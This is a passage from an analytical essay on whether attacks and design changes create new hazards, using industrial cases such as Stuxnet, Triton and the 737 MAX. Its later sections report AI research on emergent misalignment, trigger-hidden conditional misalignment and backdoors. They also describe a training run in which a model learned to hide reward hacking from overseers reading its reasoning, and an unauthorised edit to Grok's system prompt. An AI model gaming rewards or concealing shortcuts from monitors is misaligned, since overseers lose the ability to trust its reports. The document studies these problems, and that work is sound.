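The reports that came in afterwards were no better as a measure. Claims Journal (2016) reported that NHTSA examined 30 complaints from owners who suspected hacking and could not confirm that hackers had caused any of the problems. Owners filed 26 of the 30 after a magazine article about the research, according to the summary reproduced in *Ram Defect Investigation RQ15004*.

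Attackers also respond to what defenders do. When engineers close one way into a system, attackers look for another, whereas replacing a worn part does not make the other parts wear faster. A year of data on attacks through one port is therefore little help in predicting the next year's attacks if that port is now shut.

### Rating effort instead of frequency

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, analysts rate *attack feasibility* by the effort an attack needs. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), they rate each attack path high if it needs little effort, medium or low as the effort grows, and very low if it needs a very high effort. *Attack feasibility*, a glossary entry by the software vendor itemis, lists five factors analysts can use to judge the effort: time, expertise, knowledge of the target, equipment and window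 of opportunity. The entry says effort is preferred to probability because attackers don't act at random.

For medical devices, the corresponding idea is *exploitability*, or how easily someone could use a vulnerability. An insulin pump that accepts unchecked commands from any nearby phone would be highly exploitable even if nobody had ever attacked it that way. Device makers in the United States use the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which gives the current recommendations on secure design, labelling and the documents to submit before a device goes on sale.

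Feasibility ratings can go out of date suddenly. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) stressed that the Jeep attack had required extensive technical knowledge, physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code. An analyst might well have rated the attack's feasibility low for those reasons. But most of the effort goes into the first attack. As Ladkin observes, anyone who has a working exploit can sell it or give it away, and the next attacker then needs much less skill. A feasibility rating should therefore state what would change it, such as someone publishing an attack tool.

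Another drawback of ratings is that they cannot be added up. A plant manager can compare 0.05 accidents a year from attacks with 0.00001 from breakdowns, but cannot compare "medium" with either. CLOPA combines attacks and breakdowns in one sum, but this requires inventing some of the numbers, which feasibility ratings avoid. A rating is probably enough to decide whether to close an open port. Deciding how reliable a shutdown valve must be requires a number, and it is safer to try a range of attack probabilities than to trust one.

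A third approach is to decide in advance how severe an attack the system must withstand. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain that nuclear engineers choose *design basis events*, justified worst cases such as the largest credible tsunami, and show that the plant can survive them. *Design basis threats* apply the same idea to attackers. For the car, the threat might be an expert who owns an identical model and can forge the data from any one sensor. The designers then have to show that the car stays safe under such an attack, however likely or unlikely it is.

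The protection a design basis gives depends on which threats are judged credible. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it leaves out threats that people know about but consider incredible or ignore for some other reason, as well as threats that nobody has thought of. They add that listing enough events to cover the possibilities may be difficult for AI applications. If the Jeep's designers had assumed an attacker within Wi-Fi range, they could have met their design basis and still missed the attack that came through the phone network.

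### Whether a big enough jump makes a hazard new

Engineers of critical systems sometimes have to show that a dangerous failure will happen less than once in a billion hours. At that rate, 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would have about a 9% chance of even one such failure. For practical purposes the designers have ruled it out, so they may not train pilots for it or add another safeguard against it. If an attacker can then cause the failure at will, the people on board face a danger that nobody prepared for. A critic could fairly say that the attack has changed the kind of danger they face, and not just its probability.

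Defenders of Young and Leveson's view can answer that the designers must have already listed the hazard, since nobody can give odds of one in a billion for a state they have not described. The attack only means that the designers can no longer use those odds as an excuse for doing no more about the hazard.

One can also ask how large a jump in likelihood must be for the hazard to count as new. Suppose two cars have the same unprotected link. The well-made car brakes needlessly at one junction in a billion, and the badly made car at one in ten. The same attack makes both brake at every junction. If the size of the jump settled the matter, the attack would have created a hazard in the well-made car but only aggravated one in the badly made car, even though both end up in the same state for the same reason. Under that test, better-engineered cars would be open to more "new" hazards.

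*The Notion of Security Risk* lists inducing hazards separately from making them more frequent, but its examples of both involve the same malfunction in the same kind of device. In the example of an induced hazard, an intruder makes the building's protection device malfunction, which wear or a software fault could also have done. The paper therefore gives the critic less support than the separate listing might suggest.

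This defence is weaker when the designers never calculated a probability. The Jeep had a maintenance function that could disable its brakes, and the researchers found they could trigger it while the car was moving slowly. Electrical noise could in principle produce the same messages in the same order, but the chance is so small that no analyst would calculate it, and a model of the car would have no transition to the state of moving without brakes. The attack therefore adds a state to the model's reachable set $R$, although in the physical car it raises a tiny probability to a large one.

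Engineers need to know why the transition was missing from their model. If they left it out because they thought it was too rare, their estimate no longer holds after the attack, and they can make a new one with the methods above. If they left it out because they relied on a mechanism to make it impossible, like the workshop interlock on the car's brakes, they have to find out whether an attacker can defeat that mechanism, which they can't learn from records of past accidents.

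## When an attack creates a new hazard

Engineers who fit an interlock like the one on the car's brakes treat a dangerous state as impossible. An attacker who defeats the interlock makes that state possible again, and many people would call the result a new hazard. They also use the phrase for a danger that nobody had listed, and for one introduced by the attacker's own software. An attack can fit one of these three meanings well and the others poorly.

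### What "new" can mean

In the five-state model of the car, $S$ contains all the states, $H$ the hazardous ones and $R$ those the car can reach. Let $L$ be the hazards on the analysts' list, and let $S'$, $H'$ and $R'$ be the same sets after an attack. A hazard $h$ can be new in any of these ways:

- *Overlooked*: $h$ is in $H$ and $R$ but not in $L$. The car could always get into this state, and the analysts missed it. An example is the car that fails to brake because a dirty lens hides a real obstacle.
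- *Newly reachable*: $h$ is in $H$ but not in $R$, and the attack puts it in $R'$ by adding a transition. *Brakes off* becomes newly reachable when someone defeats the workshop interlock on the road.
- *Added*: $h$ is in $H'$ but not in $S$, because the attack adds the state itself. Suppose an intruder installs a program in the braking computer that obeys text messages. The car now has a sixth state, *Remote-controlled*.
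- *Hazardous through a new loss*: $h$ is in $S$ and $R$ all along, but it enters $H'$ only because the people responsible have named another loss. Suppose the car's maker has always kept recordings of passengers on a server that any employee can open. That state becomes hazardous once the maker counts disclosure as a loss.

In the last case, the attacker has not changed the system. A theft of recordings may make the maker realise that it should have counted disclosure as a loss from the start. An overlooked hazard, by contrast, leads to a loss that the team had already identified.

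Describing an added hazard requires mentioning something the attacker put in. "The car is moving with its brakes disabled" involves only parts the car always had, so that hazard is newly reachable. "The braking computer obeys text messages" is an added hazard because the original car could not do this.

If the design allowed even a rare accident to lead to the same state, that state was already in $R$, and the attack only added another cause.

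StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019), in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, describe two of these cases in engineers' terms. An attacker may make a hazardous condition realistic even though analysts had judged it not credible. An attacker may also add a capability that the designers never intended, for example by plugging in a device that gives a controller a wireless link to the outside world. They therefore think it is not enough to check that no attacker can start one of the accidents in a finished hazard report, which is roughly what Security PHA Review does.

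The answer also depends on how much detail a state includes. Gleirscher and Kugele's rule compares only the hazards active in each state. While the intruder's program waits for a text message, the car drives as usual and no listed hazard is active, so the rule groups *Remote-controlled* with *Normal*. When a message arrives and the car brakes, the rule groups *Remote-controlled* with *Hard braking* instead. The added state never appears in a description of the whole car, although it is obvious in a description of the braking computer.

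Under a broad reading of the IEC's definition, any malicious program is a new source of harm. It is harder to decide whether an attack created a new hazard when the attacker used only the equipment already in place.

### Triton

In 2017 intruders gained access to the safety controllers of a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. These controllers halt a process when they detect unsafe conditions (Jeffries, Saravia et al., 2022, *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*). Fortune (2022) reported that the refinery's work involved sulfur, and such work can cause an explosion if the process goes out of control.

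The intruders' program, known as Triton, altered a controller's software while the controller was running. According to CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), the added code let an attacker read and change the controller's memory and run further code at will. Normally, nobody can reprogram the controller unless its key switch is in the right position, but a compromised controller accepted the intruders' commands with the key in any position.

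A U.S. indictment alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to make the refinery run unsafely while it appeared to run normally. Triton instead caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. These are allegations, not court findings. Jeffries and colleagues list the potential effect as a loss of safety and the actual effect as lost production and revenue.

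For the plant as a whole, the hazard is that the process passes a safe limit and nothing shuts it down. Engineers had already considered this, since safety systems exist to prevent it. A safety system can also fail without anyone noticing, and LOPA accounts for this. This hazardous state was therefore in both $L$ and $R$, and Triton only added another way to reach it.

At the level of the controller itself, however, the attack added a hazard. The manufacturer designed the controller to fail predictably so that plants could plan for the worst case. Taking orders from an intruder while the key is in the locked position is not one of the planned failures, and any description of it has to mention the intruder's code. Under the IEC's definition, the code is a new source of harm whether one describes the controller or the whole refinery.

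Defenders of Young and Leveson's view can reply that a hazard belongs to the whole system, so a corrupted controller is only part of a causal scenario. This reply succeeds for the refinery. CISA thought that people could be harmed if the process and the safety system went wrong at once and no other safeguard intervened. It also thought it very likely that the attackers had developed something else to disturb the process at the same time, though no such program had been found. An attack on both systems would mainly be a problem of safeguards failing together, which CLOPA addresses.

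But describing only the whole refinery had a practical drawback. Jeffries and colleagues report that the people who supported the safety system could not at first tell that they had a security problem, and that the owner called in specialists only after repeated failures. Replacing a part would not have removed the intruder, as was also true of the attacked car.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malware that attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two attacks on the plant's centrifuges, whose fragile rotors normally spin at 63,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). An early version of the malware, which someone submitted to an antivirus service in 2007, trapped gas in the centrifuges so that the pressure rose. A 2009 version changed the rotors' speed instead. It ordered 84,600 rpm for fifteen minutes and, about a month later, slowed the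 rotors almost to a stop before speeding them up again.

The plant's engineers knew that both pressure and speed could damage the centrifuges. Centrifuges broke so often that the engineers had a system to isolate the failing ones while the rest kept running. Isolating several in one group raised the pressure in the others, so the engineers had also fitted valves to let gas out. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that Iran often ran the centrifuges below their nominal speed so that fewer would break.

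Looking only at the machines, Stuxnet seems to have made a familiar event, centrifuge failure, more frequent. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Albright and colleagues put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year and the peak number installed at 8,692. At that rate, at most about 870 would break in a year, or 220 in three months. They considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for the excess but left the question open. The Institute for Science and International Security (2011), which had published their assessment, later stated outright that the malware had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Langner is more cautious, because nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected.

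The false readings shown to the operators are better evidence for a new hazard. During the pressure attack, Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop to the control room's screens and automatic alarms. The plant's own control program kept running, but its commands had no effect. The attack affected only six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in a module, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), and could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious.

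Langner explains that Stuxnet did not need to replay old readings during the speed attack, although many accounts say that it did so then too. It suspended the plant's control program, so any screen connected to the controller would have kept showing the last speeds. Those looked normal because the speed hardly ever changes.

A program that hangs can freeze a screen in the same way, so an accident could have hidden the rotors' speed from the operators. But an accident could hardly have produced the state in the pressure attack, because many sensors would have had to keep reporting believable, changing values while the pressure rose, the relief valves stayed shut and the control program's commands had no effect. If a state includes what the operators see, this one was outside $R$ until the attack. It is a newly reachable hazard because it involves only pressures, valves and screens that the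 plant already had.

It is less certain that the attack also made the high speed itself newly possible. Langner writes that only a cyberattack would make the rotors' speed change, because the equipment sets it once and then holds it constant. But an engineer could presumably enter the wrong speed by mistake, and the same equipment might then run the rotors at that speed.

The best argument against counting Stuxnet's pressure attack as a new hazard is that the hazard is excessive pressure in a centrifuge, and the false readings explain why nobody stopped it. STPA-Sec also treats the false readings as part of a causal scenario. This approach works for listing hazards, because it keeps the list short and gives engineers a constraint they can test, "the pressure must stay below this value." But a safety assessment that relied on operators or alarms to notice rising pressure is still wrong, because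 both depended on the readings that Stuxnet had replaced.

The plant needed a way to check the centrifuges without relying on the infected controllers. Langner mentions that sound happened to provide one. At least 164 centrifuges slowed down and sped up together in the later attack, and staff in the hall could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

### Aurora and the power cuts in Ukraine

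Triton and Stuxnet both put unauthorized software into a plant's controllers. In the Aurora test, engineers wrecked a generator using only its breaker, the switch that connects it to the grid. They repeatedly connected the generator while it was out of step with the grid.

Under the state definition, Aurora showed no new hazard. Synchronisers exist to prevent this kind of connection, and a miswired one could cause it by accident. The IEC's definition gives almost the same answer, because the force that twisted the shaft came from the grid and the spinning machine, as it would in an accident. The only new source of harm is a person with access to the breaker.

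Only the repetition is unusual. After a single bad connection, staff would normally leave the breaker open and inspect the generator, so an accident would seldom cause several bad connections within a minute. The analysts might not have considered the whole sequence, but each bad connection in it is the same listed hazard. Aurora is good evidence of how much damage an attacker can do through ordinary controls, but it gives little support to the claim that attacks create new hazards.

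On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine by operating the companies' own control systems, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). Their malware helped them get in and delayed the repairs, but could not have caused the outages by itself. They also flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls, which blocked customers trying to report outages.

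Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) adds that the attackers had scheduled backup power to switch off for phone systems and important data centres. They also disabled the devices that control rooms used to operate the breakers remotely, and erased the disks of many computers. The companies restored power in six hours by sending engineers to switch the substations by hand.

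Every electricity distributor lists loss of supply as a hazard. A distributor might not list loss of supply combined with blocked phones, but that combination can happen without an attacker. A storm can bring down power lines and phone lines together, and real customers can overload a call centre during any large blackout. If a company had left the combination off its list, the attack revealed a hazard the company had overlooked.

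Under the IEC's definition, the program that erased the disks was a new source of harm, but the controls used to cut the power were already in the companies' control rooms.

More than two months later, the companies were still operating the substations by hand. Customers had electricity again, but this too was a hazardous state because another fault would have taken longer to repair. Ordinary breakdowns might cut the remote link to one substation, but cutting many links on the same afternoon would take a common cause, such as an attacker or perhaps a faulty software update from the manufacturer. The attack made this hazard newly reachable only if the companies' procedures had ruled out such an update.

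The attack also removed transitions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a control room has a one in two chance each hour of restoring supply remotely, while engineers who have to drive to the substations have a one in six chance. If the chance per hour is $r$, the average time without power is $1/r$, so losing remote control raises it from two hours to six. The sets $S$, $H$ and $R$ and the chance of entering the hazardous state do not change, but customers spend three times as long in that state on average. None of the senses of "new" covers this longer outage, so an analyst who looks only for new hazards will miss it.

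How serious the event seems also depends on whether it is described for the whole power system or for the individual companies. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the event affected a very small share of consumers for a few hours. They add that the three companies probably saw the effect as high or critical.

### When stopping is the safe state

Engineers often design a system to stop whenever it detects that something is wrong, which is called *fail-stop* design. In *Security Informed Safety*, Netkachova and Bloomfield give rail transport and power plants as examples, and warn that this design makes it relatively easy for an attacker to deny people the service. The attacker only has to produce a convincing sign of trouble.

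In the Triton attack, the controllers stopped the refinery twice when their internal checks failed, which probably prevented something much worse. But an attacker who only wanted to halt production would have succeeded both times.

A stopped train is normally safe because signals keep other trains away from it. But if an attacker stops all 200 trains on a city's network in the evening rush, the network becomes hazardous even though every train is in a safe state. Passengers are stuck in hot tunnels, some climb down onto the tracks, and nurses cannot get to their shifts.

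In the model, the state of the network is a combination $(s_1, s_2, \dots, s_{200})$ of the states of its trains. Nobody can work out which combinations are hazardous just by checking each train against the list for a single train. The probabilities do not carry over either. If each train spends 1% of its time needlessly stopped, independently of the others, about two are stopped at any moment, and the chance that all 200 are is

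$$0.01^{200} = 10^{-400}.$$

The trains are not independent if they share a signalling centre or a power supply. An attacker can exploit that shared equipment, but a power cut can also stop the whole network, so the hazard was in $R$ before any attack. Analysts could have listed it years earlier by studying the network, but if they had studied the trains one at a time, they would have overlooked it and the attack would seem to have created it.

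If the railway's list of losses contained only deaths and injuries, the stranded nurses would belong to the fourth case. The railway would have to add loss of transport to the list before it could call a stopped network hazardous for stranding them. The IEC's narrower definition of harm might include patients who go without care but not commuters who get home late. Under that definition, the stopping mechanism has been a potential source of harm since the day the railway installed it.

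Making trains harder to stop would not solve the problem, because it would bring back the risk of collisions. Netkachova and Bloomfield conclude that designers have to plan for recovery as well as safety. A railway might let drivers take their trains to the next station at walking pace once staff have confirmed the line is clear. The Ukrainian companies had a similar option, because their engineers could still operate the substations by hand.

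### Where the reply stops working

The view that attacks only add causes of existing hazards fits these industrial cases well, partly because the machines limit what an attacker can do. Someone who controls a refinery's computers can open valves and start pumps, but cannot make the refinery hold more fuel than its tanks allow. Analysts can list most of the serious hazards by asking where the dangerous energy and materials are and how they could escape, without considering computers.

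StJohn-Green and Wetherill describe how an attacker might command pumps in a way that sets up oscillations while the sensors also misread. They argue that it would be very hard to model all such combinations. That is true of the causes, but the outcome would still be something like a burst pipe, which is probably already on the list of hazards.

The reply is much weaker when the harm comes from a new function. Netkachova and Bloomfield say that a safety case should consider the possibility that someone will use a device to attack others. Suppose intruders use a refinery's safety controller to break into a neighbouring plant's computers. A faulty controller might flood the network with meaningless messages, but it would not search for a way into another company's systems. The hazard exists only because the intruders gave the controller a new function, so it is an added hazard even in a description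 of the whole refinery. A backdoor in an AI model raises the same problem, because someone put the hidden behaviour there.

The entry "the refinery's equipment harms other companies" would be too general to test, even though adding it to the list would let defenders say that the attack only caused a listed hazard. A useful constraint would be more specific, such as that the controller may exchange messages only with four named machines. Engineers could check that easily, but a team that thinks only about the refinery's own process has little reason to write it down.

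StJohn-Green and Wetherill suggest that an analysis which starts from the system's vulnerable states needs a second one, which starts from particular weaknesses as people discover them. For the safety controller, engineers would use the second analysis to work out what else the device could do if someone replaced its program. The answer depends on its processor, memory and network connections. An engineer can list the ways a refinery can explode without examining any of these.

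## New hazards without an attacker

Designers add functions to systems far more often than intruders do, and a new function can be dangerous even when its purpose is safety. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an aircraft whose electronics bay could catch fire. The designers add a fire suppression system and must then consider what happens if that system fails.

A fire suppression system in an aircraft bay can fail in two ways. If it does not go off during a fire, the bay burns as it would have without the system, so this failure adds no new hazard. It can also go off when there is no fire. If it works by flooding the bay with carbon dioxide, a technician inside could suffocate. That hazard did not exist before the designers installed the gas, so it is an added hazard even in a description of the whole aircraft.

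Each safeguard may bring hazards that need their own safeguards, so safety engineers repeat the analysis until the list of hazards stops changing. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term *requirements validation* for the check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. They write that all failures of modern aircraft trace back to this step, and that no accident has come from a failure to verify that the finished system met its requirements.

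### The 737 MAX

One example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing compensated with a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. When that sensor read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight, and did so again after the pilots corrected it. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

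Bloomfield and Rushby say that the designers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a single faulty sensor. Civil aviation has a rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.

The hazard was less clearly new. On earlier 737s, an electrical fault could also move the tail without a command, and pilots had a checklist for it. An uncommanded drop of the nose was therefore a known hazard. MCAS added another cause, so Young and Leveson's argument about attackers applies equally to Boeing's own engineers.

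But MCAS also changed which states the aircraft could reach. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped any automatic tail movement that was pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled this cut-off while MCAS was active, because a pilot who needs MCAS may well be pulling back already. The tail could now keep pushing the nose down while the pilot pulled up, which the cut-off had prevented. The pilots could still stop it with two switches on the console between them, if they recognised the problem in time. This newly reachable hazard arose in the same way as when someone defeats the workshop interlock on the car's brakes.

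### Parts that work as specified

The crashes began with a faulty sensor, but many hazards arise without one. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF. It applies to cars that do what their designers specified but are still dangerous, either because the specification left something out or because the sensors and software are not good enough for the situation. It also covers misuse that the designers could have foreseen, such as a driver falling asleep because the car steers itself.

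An automated car can create a hazard even when none of its parts is faulty. Suppose a delivery van ahead has a life-size photograph of a cyclist on its rear doors. The car's camera takes a sharp picture, and the detector finds a cyclist in it, as its designers trained it to. The braking computer then brakes hard for a cyclist close ahead, although the road is clear. Zoox's needless braking for cyclists near a crosswalk seems to have been a hazard of this type.

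The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are safe or hazardous and by whether the engineers know about them. Engineers redesign the car to handle known hazardous scenarios, and they drive and simulate many miles to find unknown ones. When a test driver meets the van, that scenario becomes known, but the car has not changed. It would have braked for that van on the day it left the factory. SOTIF work therefore mostly uncovers hazards that engineers overlooked, or overlooked causes of hazards they had already listed.

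The repair can create a new hazard. If the manufacturer retrains the detector to ignore flat pictures of cyclists, the car might fail to brake for a real cyclist, who also looks rather flat from directly behind. The engineers would have to check the retrained detector for new hazards, as they would a fire suppression system, even though they have not installed any new equipment.

Bloomfield and Rushby see SOTIF as one way to define a region of operation where a system stays safe, which a separate guard can then enforce. They find this much harder for foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers build into many products, because nobody knows in advance where such a model will run. Each product's developer, who usually starts by adapting a model that someone else trained, has to do most of the hazard analysis.

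### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

*Fine-tuning* is a common way to adapt a model by training it further on examples of the task. In *Emergent misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples. In each, a user asked for help with code, and the reply contained an undisclosed security hole.

The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored person might try. About 20% of its answers to eight such questions were misaligned. For instance, it wrote that AI should enslave humans or recommended something dangerous to do at home. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers had selected the eight questions, and on a larger set that they had fixed in advance the rate was about 6%. Betley, Warncke and colleagues report rates as high as 50%, depending on the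 model, in the version published in *Nature* in January 2026, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Training on the same insecure code did not cause it either when the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. Because both insecure datasets contained the same code, an engineer who inspected only the code could not have told which dataset would cause the effect.

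*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that training on incorrect advice in fields other than code also causes this misalignment, even in models that never had safety training. Three of the six studies it compares found that the misalignment set in abruptly during training, so a model that showed no problems when tested halfway through could still end up misaligned.

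Did the fine-tuning create a hazard? A developer building a coding assistant might list insecure code as a hazard but never think of dangerous advice to bored people, which would then be an overlooked hazard. The developer of the original model, though, had surely listed harmful advice and used safety training to prevent it.

The model of states and transitions is awkward here, because a language model's words are sampled partly at random and almost every possible text has some tiny probability. Strictly speaking, the harmful answers were already in the reachable set $R$ before the fine-tuning. Tests cannot show that their rate was zero. If 1,000 answers contain no misaligned one, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The case is therefore closer to the Jeep's brakes than to the workshop interlock, and the harmful answers are "newly reachable" only if a rate too low to measure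 counts as zero.

There is better evidence that the hazard was already in the model. The survey describes work that found a "toxic persona" inside models. Strengthening this pattern of internal activity makes a model misaligned, and weakening it suppresses the misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour varies across questions, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning could be used to predict how its answers to particular questions would score afterwards. If the insecure code had added an entirely new behaviour, the model's earlier activity should have held few clues to it. The fine-tuning probably brought out something the model had already learned from its original training data.

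The distinction matters to developers because a tester could not look for an added behaviour until fine-tuning was over, but can study the traces of a latent one beforehand. Retesting only the coding is not enough in either case.

Bloomfield and Rushby had already criticised AI companies for reducing risk mainly by adjusting the model, for example by fine-tuning it. They compare this to a fox guarding the henhouse, and would prefer a separate component that checks what the model does. Emergent misalignment strengthens their case, because training a model for one purpose changed how it behaved in others. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that common countermeasures can hide the misbehaviour, so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers. If a company applies one of these countermeasures and its usual tests find no problem, the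 model may still misbehave in settings the tests didn't cover.

### A penalty in the wrong place

Something similar happened at Google by mistake. Developers train models by rewarding good solutions, but a model sometimes earns the reward without doing the task, for example by altering a test so that it passes. Taking such a shortcut is called *reward hacking*. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the shortcut often appears there, which gives overseers a chance to notice it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning as well.

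Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

These percentages are shares of the shortcuts, not of all tasks. Of every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 were silent. If shortcuts became more frequent at the same rate as the signs of them, there would be 1,260 at the end, with about 459 silent, four times as many as at the start. An overseer who relied on the reasoning could have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end.

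Google analysed only one small run, which was not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why it stopped mentioning them in the first run.

The hazard is that a model takes a shortcut and its overseers cannot tell. This hazard was in $R$ from the beginning, since the model already hid one shortcut in nine. The training error made it more likely, as an attacker might have done, through a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts.

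### Two changes to Grok

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, brought up theories of a "white genocide" in South Africa. In July it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI attributed the first incident to an unauthorised change and the second to the company's own update.

A chatbot like Grok receives standing instructions, called a *system prompt*, along with each message it answers. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying the change had bypassed its code review. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and to add checks on employees who edit them.

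In its July statement, xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot. The update was active for 16 hours and was unrelated to the underlying language model, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). xAI looked for the cause with ablations, removing parts of the instructions and testing what changed. Three passages were responsible, according to the results quoted in Willison (2025). One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another was "Reply to the post just like a human".

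Musk had first said that Grok was too compliant with users and therefore open to manipulation. That explanation is compatible with the later one, because an instruction to match the tone of a post gives hostile users more control over the reply. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* notes that Grok sometimes brought up the Nazis without any prompting, so manipulation cannot explain all of the behavior.

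Whether the May change was an attack depends on what the person who made it wanted. xAI did not name the person or give a motive in its statement. An employee who deliberately evades review to make a product push a political message is probably acting against the owner's interests, which would make the change an attack. The July update was clearly not an attack. Both changes altered the instructions the model received but not the model itself, and both led to the same hazard, a chatbot posting extremist material to a large audience. Chatbots had done this for years, so the hazard was not new either time.

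The cases differ in how they could have been prevented. A reviewer who saw an order to give a set answer on a political topic would probably have stopped it, so enforcing the review should prevent a repeat of the May incident. But the same reviewer could easily have approved the instruction "Reply to the post just like a human". To catch that problem, xAI would have had to test Grok with the new instructions on many real posts before release.

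### Patches that cause outages

Sometimes a defence against attackers causes the damage. In autumn 2026 AI tools helped find serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, and organisations rushed to install patches. On 17 November an internal network of the US National Security Agency (NSA) went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not come back up after patching, including at the NSA (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press).

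*NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the network carries classified messages between employees and that the disruption lasted three days. The NSA mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance and said that its mission-critical capabilities stayed fully operational. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources who blame the patches, so Clayton's explanation is fairly well supported. Microsoft's large outage six days earlier is weaker evidence because the company traced it to a hidden defect in a network fix but did not explain what the fix was for.

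Any network operator lists loss of the network as a hazard, so the patch was a new cause of a known hazard. An intruder who exploited the PHP vulnerabilities might have brought down the same machines.

A patch can also disable several safeguards at once, as an attacker can. If a main server and its backup each have a 1% chance of failing to restart after maintenance, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. A flaw in a patch that both receive can raise that chance to 1 in 100. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Bloomfield and Rushby mention this crash as a reason to treat the distribution of updates as a source of risk.

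Staff could patch the backup first, watch it for a week and then patch the main server. But the main server would stay open to attackers that week, and they may already know about the vulnerability from the patch announcement. A longer delay lowers the risk from a bad patch but raises the risk from an attack, so a team needs to weigh both when choosing how long to wait.

### Intent or change

Attacks and ordinary engineering have each led to both old and new hazards:

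| | Existing hazard | New hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | Ukraine, 2015: intruders cut off the power with the electricity companies' own controls. | Stuxnet's pressure attack: pressure rose in the centrifuges while screens and alarms received recorded normal readings. |
| **No attack** | NSA, 2026: security patches brought down an internal network. | 737 MAX: MCAS could keep pushing the nose down while the pilot pulled up. |

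One way to find out what makes a hazard new is to keep the change in each case and swap the intent. If a saboteur at Boeing had disabled the cut-off on the control column, the aircraft could have reached the same state as it did when engineers disabled it for a good reason. If a technician at Natanz had installed a program that replayed recorded readings, to train new staff, and had forgotten to turn it off, operators would have been just as unable to see the pressure rise. Swapping the intent moves both cases to a different row of the table, but they stay in the "new" column. Likewise, the trained model in the GPT-4o experiment would be the same whether a careless company collected the insecure code by accident or an attacker planted it on purpose.

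Newly reachable and added hazards therefore depend on what someone changed in the system, not why they changed it. Overlooked hazards depend instead on what the analysts knew, so the van with the photograph surprises them even though nobody has changed the car.

Intent still influences which changes people make. Boeing's engineers did not want the tail to work against the pilot, and would presumably have fixed the problem if one of them had noticed it in time. Stuxnet's makers looked for a dangerous state and deliberately hid it. Engineers also usually know when their colleagues have changed a design, and can repeat the hazard analysis. The staff at Natanz had no reason to repeat theirs, since as far as they knew the plant had not changed.

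## How standards, laws and taxonomies classify attacks and failures

Whether a hazard is new depends on what someone changed, but most published schemes classify AI failures first by whether anyone intended harm. Others classify them by the direction of the harm, whether a threat is itself a hazard, or whether the problem predates AI agents. The same incident can therefore go to different teams, depending on the organisation's scheme.

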